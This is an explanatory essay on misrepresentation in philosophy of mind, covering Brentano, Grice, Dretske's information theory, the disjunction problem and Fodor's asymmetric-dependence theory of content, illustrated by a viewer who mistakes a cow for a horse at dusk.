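# Misrepresentation: why representation is said to be normative and causation is not

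## What does it mean for a state to represent something and to get it wrong?

A belief, a sentence or a picture misrepresents when it presents things as they are not. Philosophers of mind and language treat misrepresentation as part of the larger subject of intentionality, the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* ascribes intentionality first of all to minds and mental states, which can stand for objects, properties and whole situations. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the idea is that a mind aims at things as an archer aims at targets. Intending to do something is only one example of intentionality, since beliefs, hopes and hatreds have it too.

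Someone looks across a field at dusk, sees a cow, and thinks "there is a horse". Philosophers use several versions of this example. In the course notes *Representation and Normativity*, a man named Jones sees the cow on a dark night and says the words aloud. In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian uses "a deceptively horsey looking cow". Mistakes like this are common, but describing them precisely requires a few terms.

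When the viewer has the thought, a pattern of activity occurs in her brain. That pattern is the vehicle, the physical state or mark that carries the content. If she had written "there is a horse" on a postcard, the vehicle would have been the ink. The content is what the vehicle represents about the object, in this case that the animal in the field is a horse. One content can have many vehicles, and a vehicle and its content have few properties in common.

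Content of this sort has a correctness condition, which is how things must be for the representation to be true or accurate. The viewer's thought is true if the animal is a horse. The correctness condition of a belief or sentence is usually called its "truth condition", which Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, defines as the state of affairs that would make the symbol true if it obtained. His example is the sentence "Tom is Armenian", where Tom is Swiss. The sentence's truth condition is Tom's being Armenian. Tom's being Swiss makes the sentence false, but it doesn't make the sentence mean that he is Swiss.

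Whether a representation is correct depends on its content as well as on the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny, whose truth depends on the weather but also on its being a belief about sunshine rather than, say, heat. A misrepresentation is a representation that keeps its content even though its correctness condition is not met. When someone sees a cow at dusk and takes it for a horse, the content is "horse" but the animal is a cow, so the thought is false. If the content had been "there is a horse, or else a cow in bad light", the thought would have been true and the viewer would have made no mistake.

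The distinction between types and tokens explains how a content can stay the same in this way. A type is a kind of state, and a token is one occurrence of it. If the word "horse" is printed five times on a page, the page contains five tokens of one word type. The viewer has had thoughts of the same type before, in front of real horses. This evening's token is false, but one that occurred beside a stable yesterday may have been true. Fodor considers both tokens and types. A particular belief concerns a particular state of affairs, but one can also ask what typically causes beliefs of that type, and the typical cause need not be present on a given evening.

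### Being wrong, lacking an object, and not representing at all

The thought at dusk is false, but it is about a real animal, the one the viewer is looking at. She has put it in the wrong class. A representation can be about a thing and still fit it very poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in a discussion of the philosopher Dennis Stampe, describes a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph may look very little like Judy, but it is still a photograph of her and not of her sister, apparently because Judy played the right part in producing it.

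A child who thinks that Santa Claus will come tonight is in a different position, because the belief is about someone who doesn't exist. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue that explains the problem to AI researchers, pairs this example with the belief that the Earth is flat, which gets the shape of a real object wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether a thought about something that doesn't exist is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality sets out two classic answers. The logician Gottlob Frege held that a sentence containing an empty name has no truth value, because the name refers to nothing. Bertrand Russell treated ordinary names as disguised descriptions. On his view, a sentence about Zeus means, in part, that something fits a certain description, and the sentence is false because nothing does. Some thoughts about things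 that don't exist even seem true, such as the thought that there is no Santa Claus. So a thought of this kind is often an error, but not always.

Now suppose that a branch scrapes a wall and leaves a scratch. The scratch represents nothing. It is neither true nor false, and it is not about something non-existent. Fodor argues that resemblance is not enough for representation, so the scratch would not represent a horse just because it happened to look like one. If the scratch resembles a horse, the horse also resembles the scratch, yet nobody thinks the horse represents the scratch. A thing can also resemble many things it does not represent. A thought about one tiger is about only that tiger, even if many others look just like it.

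Of these three cases, only the viewer's and the child's require us to attribute content. To say that the viewer is wrong, we have to say what would have made her right. To say that the child's thought has no object, we have to say what is missing, and "a man who brings presents down the chimney" already states a content. The scratch has no content to compare with the world. It therefore doesn't misrepresent anything, though people sometimes call a meaningless mark a failed representation.

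### Brentano and the object that need not exist

Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy with *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He wanted a criterion that would separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physical science. Borrowing from medieval philosophy, he found it in what he called the "intentional inexistence" of an object. A person who judges must affirm or deny something, and a person who loves must love something. He claimed that no physical phenomenon shows anything like this.

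In an appendix of 1911, Brentano added a contrast that philosophers still quote. If one house is larger than another, or one thing causes another, both exist. But when someone thinks of something, "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". If he correctly denies that a thing exists, for example, he is thinking of something that doesn't exist. Brentano came to doubt that thinking of something is a relation in the ordinary sense, and proposed calling it "quasi-relational".

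Later writers often conflate Brentano's views of 1874 and 1911. According to Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, the "inexistence" of 1874 meant existence *in* the mental act and had nothing to do with non-existence. At the time, Brentano held that science studies only appearances, such as colours and sounds. Every object of thought, whether Paris or Pegasus, was an appearance in the mind, so objects that don't exist posed no special puzzle. The puzzle arose once he allowed that thought can be about things outside itself. Scholars still disagree about this history, and PhilPapers' *Brentano* reports a more recent reading on which his intentional objects were external all along. The contrast of 1911 is sound on either reading.

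Brentano also claimed that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental phenomena have it and nothing else does. Sentences look like a counterexample, since "there is a horse" is about horses and is not a mental state. A common reply is that sentences get their aboutness from the people who use them.

These passages are about missing objects rather than error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* credits Brentano with the point that one cannot have mental content without the possibility of getting things wrong, which is more than these passages support. Later philosophers made false belief the central case. Both puzzles arise because a cause has to exist to have an effect, while someone can believe in Santa Claus, or believe that a horse is in that field, when there is no Santa Claus and no horse there.

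### The project of explaining content in natural terms

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm restated Brentano's claim as a claim about sentences. One of his tests bears on error. Whether "Ava believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist" is true or false, it does not settle whether Jospin is a Socialist. Reports of knowledge fail this test because nobody can know what is false, yet knowing is surely a state that is about something. Chisholm concluded that descriptions of behaviour could never replace talk of beliefs and similar states.

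In 1960, W. V. O. Quine agreed that no such replacement was possible and concluded that we must choose between two positions. We can accept a separate science of intentional states and give up physicalism, the view that everything is physical, or we can keep physicalism and treat talk of beliefs as having no proper basis. Quine and later Hartry Field attributed versions of this problem to Brentano himself, but Crane objects that physicalism was not one of Brentano's concerns.

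Many philosophers wanted to keep both physicalism and beliefs. They hold that facts about content are explained by facts that do not already involve content, a view called naturalism about content. Fodor says that such an explanation needs, at minimum, a statement of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where C contains no words like "means", "refers" or "true". Fred Dretske compared the task to baking "a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour". With the right C, one could in principle work out from the physical facts about the viewer at dusk that her state meant "horse".

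The project draws on the idea of supervenience. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The picture on a television screen, for example, supervenes on the dots, because nobody can change the picture without changing at least one dot. Physicalists commonly hold that contents supervene on physical facts. Boghossian explains that this claim is unsatisfying by itself because it implies that some physical condition, perhaps a configuration of molecules, guarantees the belief that Lully was a better composer than Purcell, but doesn't explain how it could. A naturalistic theory of content would provide that explanation.

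Boghossian, however, is not persuaded that anyone has shown that the demand is fair. Fodor defends it by arguing that aboutness will not appear on the physicists' final list of basic properties, so if it is real, it must really be something else. Boghossian asks why a property must be identical with something on that list, or supervene on it, to be real, and he finds no obvious answer. Without an answer, the naturalist's project can still be worth pursuing, but its failure would not prove that there are no beliefs.

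### Causes, laws, norms and rules

Causes were an attractive place to look for C because some causal links already look a little like meaning. *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* (Crane 1998) gives the standard examples: clouds mean rain and smoke means fire. But this natural meaning is never false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories points out. If Colleen's spots mean measles, then Colleen has measles. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles", by contrast, means the same thing whether or not she has measles.

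The philosopher John Haugeland drew a similar distinction between responding and recognising, in a passage that Adams and Maher quote. Someone trying to recognise a thing can get it wrong, whereas merely responding to it cannot be a mistake. The viewer at dusk responded to a cow, but she also misrecognised it, so her thought fell short of some standard. Laws of nature do not seem to be standards of that kind.

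A law of nature is a generalisation about what happens, such as that stones fall when people let go of them. If a stone stayed in mid-air and nobody could find anything holding it up, physicists would conclude that they had the law wrong, not that the stone had made a mistake. A stone cannot disobey a law of nature, because a genuine counterexample shows that the supposed law was not a law.

An exception to a law is not a mistake, even though laws that allow exceptions may seem closer to standards. Trees normally add one ring a year, so twelve rings in a stump mean twelve years of growth. In a very bad season a tree may add no ring, and a forester who counts the rings will then get its age wrong. The tree has made no mistake, because the generalisation covers only years with normal weather.

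A norm is a standard that stays in force when something fails to meet it. A mother tells her son to be home by ten tonight, and he comes in at eleven. His arrival does not show that the deadline was eleven; he is late because it is still ten. A rule is a norm that covers an open-ended range of cases. Bishops in chess move diagonally, and this goes for games that nobody has played yet. When a player slides a bishop straight up the board, the move is illegal and the rule stands. (If everybody took to moving bishops that way, people might eventually say that the game had changed. A few careless beginners do not have that effect.)

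The viewer's thought seems to be like the bishop in this respect. "Horse" applies to all horses, including those she will never meet, and applying it to a cow does not change what it applies to. *Representation and Normativity* calls representations normative in the sense that they can be correct or incorrect. This sense is not a moral one, since she is not to blame for a mistake caused by bad light, and some philosophers doubt that incorrectness involves breaking a norm at all.

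Someone who takes a cow for a horse makes a mistake, unlike a stone that lands where nobody expected it to. What sets the standard that the person fails to meet, and could causes and laws alone set such a standard for a physical system?

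## Why can a causal relation not be false?

One argument that causes and laws alone could not set the standard has four steps:

1. A token can be false and keep its content.
2. If a state means whatever causes it, every token is true of its cause.
3. So content must come from a standard that tokens can fail to meet.
4. A standard that survives its own violation is a norm, not a law.

Many philosophers conclude that representation is normative, which means here that a state with content is answerable to a standard.

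The viewer's thought at dusk is an example of step 1, since it still meant "horse" even though a cow caused it. Fodor describes two ways to make the sentence "Tom is Armenian" true of Tom, who is Swiss. Tom could become Armenian, or the sentence could come to mean that Tom is Swiss. The second change removes the mistake only by replacing the claim, and according to step 1, no such replacement happens when people make mistakes.

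Fodor also gives a short argument for step 2. If a symbol has a certain state of affairs as its truth condition because that state of affairs caused it, then the state of affairs obtains, since merely possible things cause nothing. A symbol is true if its truth condition obtains, so on a theory like this every symbol that has a truth condition is true. Resemblance does not raise the same difficulty, since a picture can resemble a unicorn although there are no unicorns. Fodor does not call the argument decisive, but he holds that neither Stampe nor Dretske, who had both proposed causal theories, had found a way around it.

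### Spots, bells and gauges

The example of spots that mean measles comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957). Grice called this the natural sense of "mean". If a doctor says that a boy's spots mean measles and it turns out that he didn't have measles, she has to take back her remark. Grice contrasted this with a nonnatural sense, in which three rings of the bell on a bus mean that the bus is full. A passenger can accept that the rings mean this and still say that the conductor has made a mistake, because there are empty seats upstairs.

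He listed other differences too. A passenger can infer from the bell that somebody meant something by the rings, or at least should have, but nobody meant anything by the spots. One can also put the meaning of the rings in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), but this makes no sense for the spots.

The doctor who takes back her remark is in the same position as the physicists who watched the stone stay in mid-air. She thought a connection held, met a case where it didn't, and gave up the claim. The mistake was in her claim rather than in the boy's skin. But when the bell rings three times on the half-empty bus, nobody gives up the claim that three rings mean "full".

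This difference in how people use a word does not prove that nonnatural meaning has nothing to do with causes. Grice argued separately against C. L. Stevenson's causal theory. On that theory, roughly, a sign means something if, through conditioning, it tends to produce a certain attitude in an audience and that attitude tends to make speakers produce the sign. Grice replied that many people who see a man putting on a tail coat will conclude that he is going to a dance, but putting on the coat doesn't mean this in the way the bell means "full". Similarly, hearing that Jones is an athlete tends to make people believe that he is tall, but "tall" is not part of the meaning of "athlete". Stevenson tried to exclude "tall" by citing a rule of language that permits talk of athletes who are not tall. Grice asked why the rule permits it. Presumably it does so because "nontall athlete" makes sense,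 but then the rule presupposes the meaning it was supposed to explain.

Grice proposed that a speaker means something by intending to produce an effect in an audience, partly through the audience's recognising that intention. This gives a plausible account of the bell. The conductor intended people to believe that the bus was full, and he was wrong about the seats. But his intention and belief also have contents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Grice did not explain where those contents come from, which leaves the same question to answer about the conductor's belief.

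Dretske tried to answer that sort of question with a notion close to natural meaning, which he called information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises the theory of his 1981 book. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1, but P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. For example, a chess player may already know that his opponent's knight is on one of two squares, because pieces occupy all the other squares it could have reached. If he then hears that it is not on one of the two, he learns that it is on the other. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if the probability that there is some left, given the reading, is 1.

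Dretske had three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a mare (probability 0.91) and the information that it is brown (also 0.91), but not the information that it is a brown mare, because the joint probability could be about 0.83. Second, he held that a perfect copy of a copy should carry the same information as the first copy. If each link in a chain needed only 0.9, every link could meet the threshold while the whole chain fell below it. Third, he wanted information to be enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and six white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske thought any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary.

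The probability also has to reflect a lawful connection, not a coincidence. If two rooms are both at 72°F, the thermometer in one carries information only about that room, because its reading doesn't depend on the temperature next door. This makes information similar to thought. If all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic, a signal can carry the information that a thing is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, just as a person can believe that it is a sphere without believing that it is plastic. Dretske concluded that even thermometers and voltmeters have traces of intentionality.

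Information cannot be false. If a signal carries the information that *s* is *F* only when the probability that *s* is *F*, given the signal, is 1, then *s* must be *F*. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a duck. He also says that beliefs must be able to misrepresent, so a belief cannot simply mean whatever information it carries. Cummins sets out the difficulty in *Covariance II* and the chapter that follows it. On Dretske's 1981 theory, a state has a content only if the probability of that content, given the state, is 1. The state's meaning is the most specific content of this kind, so it is always true. Dretske saw the problem and tried to solve it by requiring the perfect correlation only while the subject is learning.

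Critics have also complained that requiring a probability of 1 is too strict. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected that no Geiger counter in a complicated experiment is perfectly efficient, and that physicists expect some false alarms and some misses. He thought it would be absurd to say that such an experiment conveys no information. Dretske held that anyone who calculates what information a gauge conveys has to treat some conditions as fixed, such as the soundness of its spring, and he admitted that this choice is partly pragmatic. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, sides with the critics. On his account, a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state of affairs, relative to some background data.

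Scarantino's account covers many more real signals, but it does not allow for error. Suppose a monkey's alarm call raises the probability of an eagle from 0.01 to 0.7, and today there is no eagle. The call did raise the probability, so it carried the information the account ascribes to it. At a probability of 0.7, we expect three calls in ten to occur without an eagle, and this was one of them. Fodor makes the general point that correlations can be better or worse, but there is no such thing as a miscorrelation.

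### A thousand animals and the disjunction problem

A theorist could apply Dretske's definition to the viewer in the field using the following invented numbers. Over several years she looks at 1,000 animals, of which 900 are horses, 50 are cows at dusk and 50 are cows by day. The brain state that most people would call her "horse" state fires for 880 of the horses, 40 of the cows at dusk and none of the cows by day. For simplicity, suppose that these frequencies match the lawful probabilities.

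| Kind of animal | Animals seen | State fires | Probability beforehand | Probability given that it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 900 | 880 | 0.900 | 0.957 |
| Cow at dusk | 50 | 40 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| Cow by day | 50 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Horse or cow at dusk | 950 | 920 | 0.950 | 1 |

We would ordinarily say that the state was right 880 times and wrong 40 times. By Dretske's definition, though, the state does not carry the information that there is a horse, because the probability of a horse when the state fires is 880/920, or about 0.957, which is less than the required 1. It does carry the information that there is a horse or a cow at dusk, because the probability of that is 1 when the state fires and was 0.95 before. No other combination of the three kinds meets the definition. "Horse or cow" fails because its probability was already 1 before the state fired. If the state means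 the information it carries, it means "horse or cow at dusk", and all 920 tokens were true, including the 40 that everyone would call mistakes.

This is the disjunction problem, the difficulty of explaining why a state means "horse" and not "horse or whatever else sets it off". Fodor, who made the problem famous, calls tokens with the wrong sort of cause "wild". A causal theorist wants to count the wild tokens as false, but they have causes too. If correlation determines content, the state should mean the disjunction, because it correlates better with the disjunction than with horses alone. Once the theorist includes cows at dusk in the content, no wild tokens are left. The theorist has made the second of the two changes to "Tom is Armenian", keeping the facts and changing the meaning to fit them.

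Cummins concludes that, on the crude causal theory, any evidence of a misrepresentation is better evidence that somebody has misdescribed the content. He considers the reply that horses reliably cause the state and cows do not, but a more detailed description can always make the cause reliable. Suppose the 40 cows all stood side-on and the other ten faced the viewer. Then side-on cows at dusk cause the state every time, and the theorist can include them in the content. Some mistakes are perfectly regular even without the added detail, as when a person takes every shrew she sees for a mouse.

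Lowering the threshold creates a different problem. With a threshold of 0.95, "horse" qualifies, but the disjunction is still more probable. Suppose the farmer buys another 50 cows, the viewer sees them at dusk, and her state fires for 40 of them. The probability of a horse, given that the state fires, drops to 880/960, or about 0.917. That is below the threshold, so her state no longer means "horse", although the only change in her is that she has seen more cows. Requiring only that the state raise the probability of a horse doesn't single out "horse" either, because the state also raises the probability of the disjunction.

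This would matter little if it affected only a few unusual states. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober accept that a theory may imply that some beliefs are never false. They object when it implies that no belief could be false, because people obviously have false beliefs.

The disjunction problem can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. She has no false belief, but the question caused a token of her "dog" state, and presumably that state does not mean "dog or question about Fido". A causal theorist has to say which causes fix the content, and explaining error is only part of that task.

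### Three relations in one thought of Paris

An old postcard shows people sunbathing on sand beside the Seine. A woman in Leeds reads it and thinks that Paris is on the coast. Reading the postcard caused the thought, and the thought represents Paris. If physicalists are right, the thought also supervenes on physical facts about her and her surroundings. All three relations hold at the same time but differ in the following ways.

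| Relation | What it relates | Must both exist? | Can it come out false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Her reading the postcard and her having the thought | Yes | No |
| Supervenience | Facts about what she thinks and physical facts | Yes | No |
| Representation | Her thought and Paris | No, only the thought | Yes, since Paris is inland |

Roche and Sober mention in passing that causation relates events, not propositions. An event happens or doesn't, but it is neither true nor false. The thought that Paris is on the coast, by contrast, has a correctness condition, namely that Paris is on the coast, and a person can have the thought even when that condition isn't met. Paris exists, but as Brentano observed, a thought can also be about something that doesn't exist.

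People can say false things about causes. Suppose the woman's husband claims that a phone call made her think of Paris, when there was no causal relation between the call and the thought. His claim is false, but there is no false causal relation in addition to it. The same goes for supervenience. If two people were physically alike in every respect, with physically identical surroundings, and had different thoughts, then thoughts would not supervene on physical facts, and the claim that they do would be false. Representation is different because it still holds when the thought is false. The woman's false thought still represents Paris.

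### From error to a norm

Steps 1 and 2 together imply that a state does not mean whatever happens to cause it. Step 3 is about what determines its meaning instead. Something has to determine that the viewer's state is true of horses, even on evenings when a cow causes it. In this argument, a standard is whatever does that.

The thousand animals illustrate step 4. Suppose someone proposes a law that the state fires only for horses. There are 40 counterexamples, so there is no such law. It is true that the state fires for most horses and most cows at dusk, but none of the 920 tokens conflicts with that generalisation, so it can't be the standard by which 40 of them were wrong. The standard that those 40 failed to meet still applied after the fortieth error. Given how philosophers use the words "law" and "norm", it was therefore a norm, although some philosophers deny that a standard of correctness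 should be called one.

The word "normative" can suggest more than these steps establish. Castellano holds that representations are essentially normative and infers that only something that can correct its own behaviour can have them. He therefore denies that the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine, contains representations. His conclusion may be right, but it needs a further premise. The viewer's thought is false even if she walks home and never finds out that the animal was a cow. Perhaps a creature that could never correct anything would have no thoughts, but the four steps don't show this.

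### Chance and determinism

Causes leave no room for error even if some laws of nature are probabilistic. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one hour has a one in 1,024 chance of lasting ten hours. If it does last that long, it is not late in the way that a boy who comes home after his curfew is late, because the law allowed for that outcome and gave its probability. If atoms of that kind lasted ten hours much more often than the law predicts, physicists would conclude that they had the half-life wrong, not that the atoms had made an error. They would treat a strict law that didn't fit their observations the same way. Dretske allows that the lawful regularity behind information may be statistical.

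Physicists speak of random errors in measurement. According to Suppes, some of these remain whatever experimenters do, because nobody can identify and remove their causes. But a scattered reading is an error only because somebody is trying to measure something. Fodor makes a related point about a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature. Nobody would say that the coin's diameter misrepresents the air temperature when his body warms it. A thermometer warmed by somebody's hand, however, does give a wrong reading of the air temperature, because the thermometer, unlike the coin, is for measuring something, even though the same physics of expansion applies to both.

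Determinism does not prevent mistakes, either. Suppose a pocket calculator has a faulty circuit and shows 54 whenever someone multiplies seven by eight. The laws of physics and the state of the circuit make 54 certain to appear, but the answer is wrong, because seven times eight is 56. It is wrong whether the rules of arithmetic apply to the calculator itself or only to its users. If the display were random and happened to show 56, the answer would be right by luck.

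Whether the viewer's brain is deterministic therefore makes no difference to the argument. Her thought "there is a horse" was false whether the light, the cow and the state of her brain made it inevitable or chance played some part. The argument depends on the difference between laws and norms, and laws, whether strict or probabilistic, can exist without any norms.

### Could causes still give rise to the standard?

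Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that representation is not itself a causal relation between a token and the thing it is about. They do not rule out that causal facts produce the standard. Being someone's cousin, for example, is not a causal relation, because two cousins may never have had any effect on each other. Yet causal facts about who had children with whom settle who is whose cousin. Something similar could be true of representation.

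A defender of the argument might reply that being a cousin involves no norm, and that norms are special because no facts about what happens can imply anything about what ought to happen. This principle is familiar from ethics, but it is an extra premise, and anyone who relies on it has to argue that it applies to the sense in which a thought is incorrect. Some philosophers reject the principle. Bickhard, in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, calls it a "false truism" and proposes to show that certain norms relevant to representation emerge from facts. Whether or not he succeeds, the four steps do not rule out that possibility.

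Step 2 also covers only the causal theory on which a state means whatever causes it. More careful theories are possible, though Roche and Sober's results are discouraging for those that use only causes and probabilities. They examined eight such theories and 240 combinations of them. Some could solve the disjunction problem, and others could explain why a state means "horse" and not, say, the pattern of light that a horse produces on the retina, but none could do both.

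Fodor still considered causal theories the best hope for explaining content, and he did not present the argument as a refutation of them. He concluded only that the conditions for a symbol to be true must go beyond those that determine what it represents. He took from the coin and the thermometer the idea that these further conditions might involve purpose. Somebody made the thermometer for a purpose, and that kind of purpose involves a mind. If nature also contained purposes that nobody intended, they might supply a standard without presupposing any content.

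Another possibility comes from the distinction between types and tokens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, Stampe's theory concerns causal relations between individuals, whereas Fodor's later theory concerns lawful connections between properties. A connection between properties can hold when no horse is present. While the viewer is looking at the cow, it is still true that horses generally set off her "horse" state, and perhaps this gives the state its content. But cows at dusk generally set it off too. A causal theorist who wants to say that the viewer made a mistake has to find a difference between the two connections and describe it without mentioning what her state means.

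## Can a refined causal theory explain error?

A causal theorist needs a reason why horses, but not cows at dusk, determine what the viewer's state means. If there is such a reason, a cow can cause the state without becoming part of its content, so the viewer's thought at dusk can be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the recurring problem is that attempts to supply this reason risk reintroducing facts about meaning.

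### What the state indicated in training

In his 1981 book, Dretske looked for the reason in the thinker's past. Suppose a farmer taught the viewer about horses when she was a child, showing her horses, cows and donkeys at close range in daylight and correcting her until the state occurred only when she was looking at a horse. The probability of a horse, given the state, was then 1, and the training ended. After that she relies on the state, for instance when she decides whether to fetch a saddle. Years later a cow at dusk sets it off, and she relies on it as before. The state's content comes from the training, so it can differ from what causes the state now, and her thought is false.

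Fodor objected that this depends on luck. If a cow had walked past at dusk during training, it would have set off the state too. Because Dretske's probabilities reflect lawful connections, that possibility keeps the probability of a horse, given the state, below 1 even if no cow walked past. The state therefore indicated "horse or cow at dusk" during training, so the adult viewer makes no mistake.

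Dretske could reply that only the animals she actually saw should count. But suppose all the farmer's horses happened to be brown. Then the probability of a brown horse, given the state, was also 1 during training. Dretske takes the most specific content that meets his condition, so the state would mean "brown horse", and she would be wrong about the first grey horse she met. He required lawful connections to exclude coincidences like this one.

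Another possible reply is that the farmer was teaching her about horses and would have corrected her about the cow. He probably would have, but his intention to teach her about horses has a content of its own, so this reply explains her content by means of his.

In *Covariance II* and the following chapter, Cummins adds that people seem to learn to recognise things without ever becoming perfect at it. If only perfect learning fixes content, then perhaps no learning fixes it. A theory about training also does not cover innate representations. And it is hard to say when training stops, since children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before their use becomes consistent.

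A defender of Dretske might exclude cases at dusk because the farmer taught her in daylight. But then the daylight would be what lets her tell horses from cows, whether or not anyone had trained her.

### What would cause the state if all went well

Stampe proposed that a state represents whatever would cause it under normal conditions, and Fodor briefly favoured a similar idea. The theory fits the example of the thousand animals in the previous section, because the viewer's state fired for none of the 50 cows she saw by day. If normal conditions include daylight, the state means "horse", and the 40 firings for cows at dusk were errors. The theory also applies to innate states.

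The theorist has to say what the good conditions are. "Conditions in which she recognises animals correctly" would be circular, because recognising something correctly involves representing it. The theorist could avoid the word "correctly" by listing physical conditions, such as a certain amount of light, a distance of less than fifty metres, nothing in the way and no drugs in the perceiver's blood. But daylight helps people recognise horses and makes it harder to recognise stars, so the theorist would have to know which of them the perceiver's state was about before deciding whether to list daylight.

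Fodor raised a further difficulty. Even if the state means "horse" in daylight, at dusk it responds to horses and to many cows, so one could say that it means "horse" by day and "horse or cow" at dusk. The perceiver would then never be wrong. The theorist wants the state to keep its daytime meaning at dusk, but a list of physical conditions gives no reason why it should. One could instead build the conditions into the content, so that the state always means "horse in good light", but then the perceiver would be wrong at dusk even about a real horse.

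Even in good light, a viewer won't reliably have the right thought unless she pays attention and knows roughly what horses look like. Protons are a clearer example, since they cause thoughts about protons only in people who have instruments and know some physics. Fodor replied that a theory of content need not describe what happens between the object and the thought. It is enough that protons reliably cause "proton" thoughts by some mechanism or other, and one can say this without using semantic words.

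Cummins agrees that one can say it but doubts that it explains anything. He imagines someone who asks what caloric is (the substance that supposedly makes things hot) and is told that it is whatever increases in a pan of tap water on a lighted stove. This answer isn't circular, but it doesn't help anyone understand caloric. Fodor also accepts a psychology in which people recognise protons by making inferences from what they already represent. If representation explains the correlation between protons and thoughts about them, Cummins argues, the correlation cannot also explain representation. This criticism is most serious for someone who wants to know why a state has its content, and matters less to someone who only wants a true condition for having that content, stated in non-semantic terms.

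### Do cows depend on horses?

Fodor's later theory, which he published in 1987, replaces good conditions with a relation between causal laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three conditions, which together are enough for the viewer's state to mean "horse":

1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, and the horses' causing it does not depend in the same way on the other causes.
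3. This dependence holds at the present moment. It is not a matter of which connection came first.

For the cow, the second condition requires two counterfactuals to be true:

- (A) If horses did not cause the state, cows at dusk would not cause it either.
- (B) If cows at dusk did not cause the state, horses still would.

Both (A) and (B) seem plausible. Cows at dusk set off the state because they look like horses in bad light. The viewer could learn to look for horns and stop making the mistake, and she would still recognise horses. If (A) and (B) are true, the content of the state is not "horse or cow at dusk", so her thought about the cow is false. The theory also deals with the question about Fido, since Fido makes people think of a dog only because dogs in general do.

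The third condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate because food did so first, but salivating isn't a thought about food.

Cummins tests counterfactuals like these by asking which link in the causal chain would have to break. His example is someone who mistakes shrews for mice, but the test also applies to mistaking cows for horses. Horses produce a horsey look, which causes the state, and cows at dusk produce the same look. The connection between an animal and the state could therefore fail either between the animal and the look or between the look and the state.

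| Link that breaks | (A) No horses, so no cows | (B) No cows, but still horses |
|---|---|---|
| From the horsey look to the state | True, since neither animal sets it off | False, since neither animal sets it off |
| From the animal in question to the horsey look | False, since cows at dusk still set it off | True, since horses still set it off |

Neither way of breaking the chain makes both counterfactuals true. To get the result he needs, Fodor has to break the first link when he evaluates (A) and the second when he evaluates (B). Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against doing this, but he finds it hard to believe that a state means "mouse" and not "mouse or shrew" because of a pair of counterfactuals that need such careful handling.

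The table also helps in assessing the charge that the theory presupposes meaning. The viewer's state is a pattern of activity in her brain, and it would be strange if cows could produce that pattern only because horses can. The obvious explanation is that the state means "horse" and that she takes the cow for a horse. This would account for the asymmetry, but it relies on the meaning that the asymmetry was supposed to explain. An explanation in terms of looks doesn't rely on meaning, but it gives an asymmetry only if someone chooses the links in the right way. A defender of Fodor needs a non-semantic reason for that choice, and it is not clear what that could be. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a doctoral dissertation, finds a similar circle in Fodor's account of error as the misapplication of a symbol, because the notion of applying a symbol depends on concepts that the account should explain.

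Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that some causes of the brain state don't depend on horses. A surgeon with an electrode in the right place could produce it even if horses never did. The second condition then fails, and the theory doesn't imply that the state means "horse". Electrodes could presumably produce nearly any brain state, so the theory would apply to very few thoughts, if any.

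Sometimes the dependence runs both ways. Cummins describes a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews, and one girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and couldn't tell one from a shrew. She would not respond to shrews if the tribe didn't need mice, and she would not respond to mice if she hadn't practised on shrews. Cummins thinks her state still means "mouse", because Broomhilda knows that only a mouse will work in the potion. Fodor answers that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. Cummins calls this ad hoc, and it doesn't obviously help, because she now responds to mice and shrews in the same way. The viewer is an easier case for Fodor, since by day she can tell a horse from a cow.

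### Correlation without certainty

All these difficulties arose from trying to find circumstances, or a special kind of law, that would single out horses. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider a theory that needs neither. It says that a belief has a certain content exactly when the two are positively correlated. A positive correlation allows exceptions, so false beliefs are possible.

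The viewer's state is positively correlated with horses, so "horse" qualifies as its content, and her 40 mistakes count as mistakes. But "horse or cow at dusk" also qualifies, and if that is the content, she was never wrong. The theorist has to choose between the two.

An obvious suggestion is that the stronger correlation wins. Roche and Sober discuss several ways of measuring its strength. One is the increase in probability, P(X | fires) − P(X). Another is the correlation coefficient that statisticians use:

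r = [P(X and fires) − P(X)P(fires)] / √[P(X)P(not X)P(fires)P(does not fire)]

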